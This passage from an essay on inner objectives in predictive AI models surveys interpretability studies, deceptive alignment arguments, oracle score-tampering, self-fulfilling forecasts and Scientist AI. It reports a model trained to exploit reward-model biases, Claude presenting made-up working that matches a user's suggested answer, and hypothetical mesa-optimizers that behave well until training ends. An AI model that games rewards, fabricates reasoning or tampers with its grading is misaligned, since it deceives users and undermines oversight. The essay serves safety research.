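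The experiment with "green" gives some reason to doubt that the model keeps checking its choice of word. "Green" does not rhyme with "fall", so a process still comparing candidates by rhyme should have rejected it. Instead, the model wrote a sensible line ending with it. The injection may have been too strong to overcome, but the result fits a model that commits to a word and then writes towards it.

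Jacopin argues for early commitment of this kind, where "early" refers to the network's layers, not the words of the poem. In Gemma 2 2B, rhyming words appear in the middle layers and persist to the output, and no later layer reverses the choice even when it is wrong. In Llama 3.2 1B, they appear but fade before the last layer. Jacopin describes this second pattern as search without commitment and suggests that commitment may require more than 16 layers, but the correction calls this a hypothesis, since it rests on two models. The term "search" also goes beyond the evidence, because the appearance of suitable words in the middle layers does not show that anything compared them. In the chess network discussed earlier, by contrast, the last layers often overrode a solution that earlier ones had favored.

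The path-finding models provide the best evidence that a predictor represents more than one option. Each graph had two correct paths and one decoy. When a model output one correct path, its activations from before the first step also contained information about the other. They contained 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct path as about the decoy on short paths, and about 1.5 times as much on longer ones. A model that found both paths and then chose between them would produce this pattern, but a model that traced every connection back from the goal would also find both. Since the two paths were equally correct, the task did not require the model to rank them.

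Nainani and colleagues found two plans competing in the pretrained Gemma-2-2B on a problem that required computing tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid. The model had active features for a "2" that belongs in the correct formula and for a minus sign that belongs in a wrong one, and it wrote the wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the correct one. The plans clearly affected each other's chances, but the model may have written whichever formula had the stronger features, without evaluating either.

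### A target that lasts for one line

In one respect, a planned rhyme looks more like an objective than the regression networks' inner loss does, because it seems separable. When researchers replace "rabbit" with "green", the model writes a different line that leads to the new word.

When a language model plans a rhyme, the planned word is one of the options, and the mesa-objective would be whatever led the model to choose it. A chess player who is persuaded to go after a knight instead of a pawn still wants to win the game. Similarly, "rabbit" is the model's target for one line because the prompt asked for a couplet and the first line ended in "grab it". A different first line would have produced a different target. The tendency to look for a rhyme does carry over to new couplets, but it could be a habit that makes predictions more accurate, in which case the overall criterion would still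 be prediction.

Another experiment by Lindsey and colleagues has the same structure. They asked Claude for a calculation it could not do unaided and told it the answer the user had got by hand. The last step was to multiply by 5 and the suggested answer was 4, so Claude divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the result of the previous step. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude's working changed to match. The target again came from the prompt. A wish to agree with the user would be a more stable objective than the target and could explain why Claude adopted it, but the researchers could not trace what made Claude use the hint.

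They did find something more stable in a model that Marks and colleagues had given a hidden goal. Marks and colleagues trained the model on documents describing supposed biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it further, partly with reinforcement learning, to exploit some of these biases. It also began to exploit others that had appeared only in the documents, such as a preference for poems followed by a verse about the poem itself.

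A feature representing these biases was active in all 100 short dialogues the researchers tried, but in only one when they presented the same questions without the dialogue format. Suppressing this feature and related ones reduced the probability of starting the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. This criterion did not depend on any one prompt, and it affected behavior that nobody had directly trained. Even so, the experiments do not show the model comparing possible answers by how highly a reward model would score them. One of its trained habits, recommending chocolate in recipes, came mostly from pathways that did not involve these features.

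Nobody has found a comparable criterion in a model that has only been pretrained. One might look like the hidden goal, whose features stay active across many topics and influence the answer to each. The features for a planned rhyme also influence what the model writes, but they do not stay active across topics.

### What a misgeneralized plan would look like

Suppose a model had learned from couplets in which each second line rhymed with the line before it, and someone then asked it for a four-line verse in which the third line rhymes with the first. If the model stored a rhyme for the second line and wrote a fluent third line leading to it, it would be planning competently towards the wrong target. If it failed to produce any rhyme, that would be a failure of capability. Researchers could confirm the first diagnosis by replacing the stored rhyme with one that matches the first line. If the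 model then wrote a good third line, this would suggest that it could still plan in the new verse form and that only its target had been wrong.

The closest example so far is the pretrained Gemma-2-2B's wrong formula for tetrahedral numbers. Suppressing the wrong plan was enough to produce the right answer, so the model had the ability it needed. In another problem, the model had to arrange digits into the largest possible number. The tuned version planned to sort them, while the pretrained version planned towards the word "max" and never sorted anything. The pretrained version had no correct plan here, so its failure looks more like a lack of ability. Both were ordinary beginners' programming problems, so neither case involved a distribution shift.

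Claude's backward calculation also looks like competent work towards the wrong target, but that target came from the user's hint, and the experiment did not compare the prompt with the model's training data. None of the seven studies trained a model on one kind of input, tested it on another and checked whether it planned towards the wrong target.

The path-finding models would suit such a test because they learned only to predict tokens and their training data are fully known. In the easier version of the task, every correct path had four nodes, so a model could have learned either to reach the goal or merely to produce a connected path of four nodes. Researchers could give it graphs in which the only route to the goal has five nodes and another path reaches a dead end at its fourth. If the model reliably followed the path to the dead end, they could look for that endpoint in its activations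 before the first step and test whether replacing it with the real goal corrected the path.

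## Whether it matters that the network never acts

Whether a predictor's inner objective is harmless depends on what the objective is and on what people do with the predictions. A path-finding model that planned towards a dead end would output a wrong path, but it would not follow it. A predictor's objective may therefore seem harmless because it concerns only a computation, while the earlier argument was that dangerous objectives concern outcomes in the world.

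### Three objectives a predictor might have

Suppose a network reads a bank's records and estimates the chance that the bank will fail within a year. It might do this by searching for the hypothesis that best fits the records. Its objective would then be a low inner loss on the current input, like the inner losses researchers have found in small sequence predictors. The records do not change while the network runs, so influencing the bank could not lower this loss.

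The network might instead aim for accurate predictions in general, including answers to questions nobody has asked yet. Influence over the world would then help it achieve that aim. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, point out that a system that maximized its long-term accuracy might do so by making the world more predictable. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that a model might try to influence how many predictions people ask it for.

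A third possibility is an objective about some state of the world, such as the survival of a certain bank or a low number in the computer memory that stores the network's loss. The network could give accurate estimates for as long as accuracy served that objective.

All three objectives could produce the same estimates on old records, so the training loss alone would not distinguish them. A network that minimizes an inner loss has no reason to interfere with anything. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether a network that has only learned to predict could come to aim for general accuracy or for a state of the world.

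### Deciding what to think about

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that advanced systems trained to predict what people would do are very unlikely to cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did so would be a very poor imitation of a human. They respond to six arguments for the opposite conclusion. One of these, which they call the Attention Director argument, comes from a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk.

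The argument is that very good prediction sometimes requires deciding what to examine and what to think about next. To forecast a bank's future, for example, a process inside the network might have to decide whether to look at its loans or its deposits. These decisions need a goal, which is to make the prediction accurate. Most goals are easier to achieve with control over humanity and all its resources, so a capable enough process would realize this and try to gain control.

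Cohen and Hutter first reply that control is most useful for long-term goals, while a single prediction is over quickly. Their main reply concerns the model of each option's consequences that the process would need to choose between its options. In what they call Model N, a choice affects only the network's own computation, and nothing that happens after it ends matters. In Model M, the choice changes the state of a particular computer on Earth, and through it the rest of the world.

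Both models fit everything the process has experienced. Engineers build computers so that a calculation does not disturb anything outside it before it produces an output. The process's choices have therefore never had a visible effect outside the computation while it was running, and nothing that happens afterwards can make that prediction more accurate. Model N is much simpler, and a good learner prefers the simpler of two models that fit equally well. The process would then have no reason to consider its effects on the outside world, let alone try to control it.

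Model M needs an additional link that Model N does without, even if a network able to predict people already has a lot of information about Earth, including that it contains computers that run networks. Cohen and Hutter argue that a model used for making choices must also cover the choices that the process does not make. It must predict what would happen if a particular computer examined the deposits when in fact it examined the loans. The link is needed because facts about Earth do not settle which part of it the options should change.

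This reply is fairly convincing for training on fixed data, where the additional link would never improve a prediction. But Model N may not be much simpler, because the link might be a small addition to a network that already represents computers in detail. Researchers also disagree about what kind of simplicity gradient descent favors. Finally, the reply concerns only what the process takes into account. A forecast could still cause a run on the bank even if nothing in the network represented that effect.

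### Simulated planners

Yudkowsky made another argument in 2023, which Cohen and Hutter call the Rational Subroutine argument. If a system can simulate a person working out how to reach a goal, then some part of the system can work out how to reach goals. That planner might discover that the best way to reach its own goals is to take control of humanity.

Cohen and Hutter reply that a planner needs a goal, a set of available actions and some account of what those actions do. Suppose a network predicts the behavior of a person who wants to have computers manufactured and can send emails and make payments. The simulated planner may work out which emails to send, but nobody sends them, because the network uses the plan only to make its prediction. If the available actions were instead to write values into the memory of the computer running the network, working out a plan would also carry it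 out. But people do not choose among actions of that kind, so a network does not need such a planner to imitate them.

Cohen and Hutter also distinguish human planning, which is fairly good and a bit lazy, from planning that uses every available resource. This distinction helps answer a 2019 argument by David Krueger that resembles goal misgeneralization. "Achieve this in the best possible way" may be a simpler idea than "achieve this as a person would", so an imitator might learn the simpler one. Cohen and Hutter reply that the training data rule this out, since nobody in the data takes over the world to make sure of finishing a task. Even if people's choices happened to be perfect in some contexts, a model that planned perfectly in those contexts and imitated people elsewhere would be more complicated than one that imitated people everywhere.

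Another dispute shows how much researchers disagree on this kind of question. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post by Cohen, describes an imitator that considers many models of a person at once and asks the person for help when plausible models disagree. If the correct model is among those it considers, this limits what a mesa-optimizer could accomplish. But many treacherous models might predict the person perfectly until a wrong prediction would do the most damage.

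One commenter estimated how many questions a simplified version would have to ask. Let δ be the probability it gives the correct model at the start, and ε the total probability it gives to treacherous ones. The number of questions is then roughly

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

At first, each question eliminates about half of the remaining probability, but later ones might each eliminate only a single treacherous model. If ε is 1/100 and δ is 1/1000, the imitator asks about 17 questions. But another commenter thought there was a significant chance that treacherous models are at least 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable as the correct one, which would mean about 10³⁰ questions. Nobody had a way to measure this ratio, but the post's author was more optimistic, partly because many treacherous models might choose the same opportune moments and so be eliminated together.

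The same commenter made a point that bears on the Attention Director argument. The simplest program that predicts well on a real computer probably has to reason about which aspects of reality matter and attend to those. Cohen and Hutter can accept this, because their reply concerns only what such a process would believe about its effects. But it means a process with a goal may be part of the simplest good predictor, so a preference for simple programs would not remove it.

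### Behaving well until training ends

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described a further risk called deceptive alignment. A mesa-optimizer might do well on the base objective during training so that training leaves its own objective unchanged, and then pursue that objective after training. They argued only that this could happen, and their examples were reinforcement-learning agents. Cohen and Hutter give two reasons to doubt that the risk applies to imitators too, though they report that Hubinger and many others think it does.

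The first is that the mesa-optimizer would need several beliefs that predicting people does not require. It would have to believe that it runs on a computer on Earth, that its present output affects how training changes the network, and that its later outputs will affect the world. But a process can help with predictions just as well if it assumes that nothing exists after the current prediction, and it needs no view about which part of the world it is.

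The second reason is that training would probably remove the deceptive part gradually. To imitate people well, the network must contain a part that works out what a person would do. During training, the deceptive part's only useful contribution is to let that answer through, and as Cohen and Hutter put it, "A rock could do that." Gradient descent could replace the deceptive part with a constant and use its weights to improve the predictions.

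The two parts might share weights, which would make this harder. Cohen and Hutter compare this case to a network that learns to name the subject of a picture and the artist of a recording, and then trains only on pictures. Its ability to recognize artists will fade as the shared weights adapt to the pictures. They expect the same to happen to a deceptive part, but they do not consider the argument conclusive because it depends on the network's architecture. It also assumes that training continues long enough and that the deceptive part cannot make itself useful in some other way.

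### Forecasts that make themselves true

So far, the predictions have not affected the events they are about. Suppose instead that depositors read the forecast about the bank. If the forecast puts the chance of failure below 50%, they stay calm and the actual chance is 5%. If it is any higher, they withdraw their money and the actual chance is 99%. Let *f*(*q*) be the chance of failure after a published forecast of *q*. A forecast is consistent with its own effects if

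$$q = f(q)$$

Both 5% and 99% satisfy this equation, so the network could publish either one and be right about the probability. But when the forecast matches the true probability, the expected squared error is *q*(1 − *q*), which is lower for a forecast of 99% (0.0099) than for 5% (0.0475). A predictor that chose its forecast to minimize its error would therefore publish 99% and cause the bank run.

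Training on old records does not reward a network for causing bank runs, because each bank in them has already failed or survived. If developers publish the forecasts and then train on the results, the forecasts can affect the outcomes, but gradient descent still only moves each forecast towards the outcome that followed it. A network whose forecasts began near 5% would stay there, as would one that began near 99%. But if the developers ran several networks and kept the one with the lowest error, they would select the one that caused bank runs, although nobody intended that and the network might not represent the effect.

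One remedy is to ask the network what would happen if nobody ever saw its forecast. The answer would be 5%, however the depositors would have reacted to a higher number. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes this as significant progress, but notes that some incentive to manipulate the world could remain if the model's objective extended beyond its present prediction. It therefore still matters what objective the network has learned.

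### The debate about oracles

An oracle is a system that only answers questions. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, explained how developers might train one without rewarding self-fulfilling answers. In randomly chosen episodes, they hide the oracle's answer from everyone until an independent process has recorded the correct one. A computer then compares the two answers and adjusts the oracle. In all other episodes, people read the answer and the oracle does not train on it. The oracle cannot tell in advance which kind of episode it is in, so if it behaves well in training, it should also behave well in use.

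Wei Dai originally wrote that a secure version of this procedure would rule out both self-fulfilling predictions and tampering with the score. The researcher Alex Turner objected that the computer that calculates the score is a physical object, which the oracle might find a way to influence. Making the computer harder to tamper with would not help enough if the oracle was still looking for ways to do so. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that gradient descent would not optimize for tampering, so the real question was what inner objective the oracle would learn.

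Wei Dai then distinguished two objectives that would look the same throughout training if no tampering occurred. One is to minimize the actual difference between the oracle's answer and the recorded answer. The other is to minimize the number the grading computer produces, which an oracle could also do by interfering with the computer. At first only the second seemed dangerous, but Wei Dai soon noticed that an oracle could also reduce the actual difference by changing the recorded answer. A safe oracle would have to minimize the difference while treating the recorded answer as something it could not change, even if it could. Wei Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and wondered whether training could produce it.

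Whether "match the recorded answer" is an objective about the computation or about the world thus depends on whether the record is fixed or something to change. Cohen and Hutter's argument gives a reason to expect the safe version, in which the record is fixed, because a process that uses Model N has never represented the record as something it could affect.

In a related discussion, another participant also thought tampering unlikely, but because inner objectives tend to be simple substitutes for the base objective, much as evolution gave animals an aversion to pain rather than a wish to spread their DNA. An objective about the contents of a memory location would require an elaborate model of the computer. Wei Dai answered that a simple substitute would give worse answers on varied enough questions, so further training might eventually replace it with the elaborate one. Someone else suggested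 that a system that kept learning while in use might learn that accurate answers always matched the contents of a certain memory location, and its goal could then shift from the accurate answers to the memory contents. Nobody in these discussions cited an experiment in which either change had happened.

The participants also disagreed about whether an oracle might sacrifice accuracy now for accuracy later. Hubinger found it quite plausible that ordinary training could produce such an oracle, because agents that care about more than the present question might be simpler or easier to find. Wei Dai expected gradient descent to remove this tendency, since any sacrifice would increase the loss on the current question. Both may be right, because an oracle that cared about its future accuracy but never found a useful sacrifice during training would have the same loss as one that did not care, and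 gradient descent would have nothing to correct.

Hubinger therefore disagrees with Cohen and Hutter about which is simpler, a process that has goals concerning later questions or one that considers only the current prediction. For a network that answers each question separately, Cohen and Hutter have the better case, because nothing in its task connects one question to the next. Other training methods could create a connection. One participant imagined a method that left a network unchanged when it succeeded and scrambled its weights when it failed. Over time, this would favor networks that somehow arranged to succeed at every later question.

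### Scientist AI

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system designed to be non-agentic. One part generates theories to explain the data, and another uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is. They think dangerous agency requires intelligence, ways of affecting the world, and goals. Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it could affect the world only by reporting probabilities, and they tried to design it to have no goals.

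On one account, a system has goals if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. By that definition, a classifier trained in the ordinary way to give accurate probabilities has no goals, but one whose loss gives twice as much weight to one class has a preference. This distinction concerns the base objective, and a neutral loss is not enough to show that the network's own objective is neutral.

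Bengio and colleagues accept that agency might emerge anyway and suggest several precautions. Training would use a fixed set of data, with no feedback from the real world. The system would keep no memory between questions, so it could not easily carry out a plan across them. Each question should have only one correct probability, because a hidden agent could exploit any choice between equally good answers. A question with an impossible premise allows such a choice, since no answer would be wrong, so the system should reject it.

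They also expect hidden agendas to be improbable because an agenda makes a theory longer. Under their assumptions, ten extra bits of instructions make a theory's prior probability 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times lower. This is a good argument about the system's written theories, but the neural network that estimates the probabilities could contain an agenda that appears in none of them. For that network, they argue that scheming would use up computation needed for prediction. Like Cohen and Hutter's argument about deceptive alignment, this works only if training finds the improvement that would come from removing the agenda.

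### Training that ignores consequences

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) turned part of the proposal into a mathematical argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. It concerns the component that answers questions, which they call the Predictor. The training data would label most text as something a person said, so that the Predictor learns to explain people's goals rather than imitate them. Training would also have to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that none of the loss, the weight updates or the choice of which version to keep may depend on the predictions' effects. This would forbid the selection that produced bank runs in the earlier example.

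They illustrate the idea with a counter that moves up or down by one at each step. If the Predictor gives a chance between 25% and 75% that the counter will go up, that becomes the actual chance, so every forecast in that range is correct. A Predictor could steer the counter toward 10, while keeping every forecast calibrated, by forecasting 75% whenever the counter was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above.

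Up and down are symmetrical in this situation, so a consequence-invariant Predictor must treat them alike. If it gives 75% at position 3, it must give 25% at position −3. It therefore cannot steer the counter to 10 from both sides. As Bengio and colleagues note, it could still steer the counter to zero, because that pattern is also symmetrical. The condition rules out only goals that favor one outcome over others that are equivalent under the symmetry. Bengio and colleagues require this symmetry of the training process, but not of every Predictor it produces, since a partly trained network will make lopsided errors.

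An inner optimizer might still arise and pursue something that training never rewarded. Bengio and colleagues reply that, wherever the danger comes from, a dangerous Predictor would have to make many errors that fit together, such as repeatedly underestimating the risks of the steps in a harmful plan. They compare Predictors with similar losses and prove that

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous Predictor}) \le C \times R$$

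Here *R* is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors at any level of loss before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

The proof is short because most of the argument is in its assumptions. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because few patterns of error would support a harmful plan, and that *C* is modest because no training signal points towards those patterns. But nobody can calculate either number directly. Finding many dangerous Predictors with similar losses could refute a low value of *R*, but failing to find any would not confirm it. If training favors networks that search internally because search improves predictions, the crucial question is how often that search also leads to coordinated underestimates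 of harm, which the proof does not answer. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, describes the argument as a formal case that depends on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee.

### Running a predictor in a loop

A language model that has only learned to predict text can become part of an agent. A program puts a goal in the model's input, carries out whatever action the model writes, and adds the result to the next input. As Bengio and colleagues explain, the model still only predicts what a person with that goal would write. But the loop gives it a goal, ways to affect the world and a record of what has happened. Developers now routinely run language models like this, usually after training them further with reinforcement learning.

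Cohen and Hutter found a step missing from the Rational Subroutine argument, because when a plain predictor simulates a planner, nobody sends the emails the planner comes up with. The loop supplies that step by having a program send them. The system can then pursue the planner's goal even if the network itself has no mesa-objective.

Cohen and Hutter think an accurate imitator would still be limited by what people can do. Their example is a system that continues a story about a superintelligent AI taking over the world. A human author does not know how to take over the world, so a good imitation would not contain a working plan, even if the system were connected to the internet. This is reassuring about a single imitator, but Bengio and colleagues point out that many copies could run in parallel and communicate much faster than people, so a group might achieve more than the people they imitate.

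The loop's effect depends on the network's own objective. If the network minimizes an inner loss on its input, it will keep doing so, but it will now act on its mistakes. For example, if it controls a heater and has fitted a slope of 0.4 where the correct slope is 2, as in the regression example with mispaired data, every correction it makes will be a fifth of the right size. If its objective is accurate prediction in general, the loop gives it a new way to succeed, because its outputs become part of what it has to predict. It could, for instance, write repetitive text, which is easy to predict. A network whose objective is some state of the world can start to bring that state about.

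Running the loop alone does not create such objectives. If the weights no longer change, Model N is still used only to help with the current prediction, since each output affects the world only after the computation that produced it has ended. Further training can change this if developers reward the network for results that arrive many steps later. The network will then do better if it represents how its outputs affect the world, and Model N will no longer fit its experience. Cohen and Hutter regard long-term planning agents of this kind as a serious threat, and Bengio and colleagues warn that training the Predictor on the results of its own actions would bring back the pressure they want to exclude.

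Scientist AI would put any goals in the surrounding program, or scaffold, where people could inspect them. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), the scaffold proposes installing a software patch and the Predictor forecasts what would follow. The scaffold would also choose between forecasts when several would be self-fulfilling. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) offers a fixed rule for that choice, so neither the scaffold nor the Predictor has any discretion. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the whole system may be an agent even if the Predictor is not, and they leave the safety of such agents to future work.

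In this arrangement, the Predictor's inner objective matters a great deal even though the Predictor never acts, because the scaffold blocks an action if the Predictor estimates that it would raise the odds of harm too much. If a patch would raise the chance of a serious failure from 1% to 20%, but the Predictor estimates a rise to only 2%, the scaffold may install it. According to the formal argument, long runs of such errors are rare because many separate errors would have to fit together. But one faulty criterion can cause many errors in the same direction, just as a regression network that minimized the mispaired loss would underestimate every label. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility, that dangerous Predictors might not be rare if harmful errors lie along directions in which Predictors with the same loss commonly differ.
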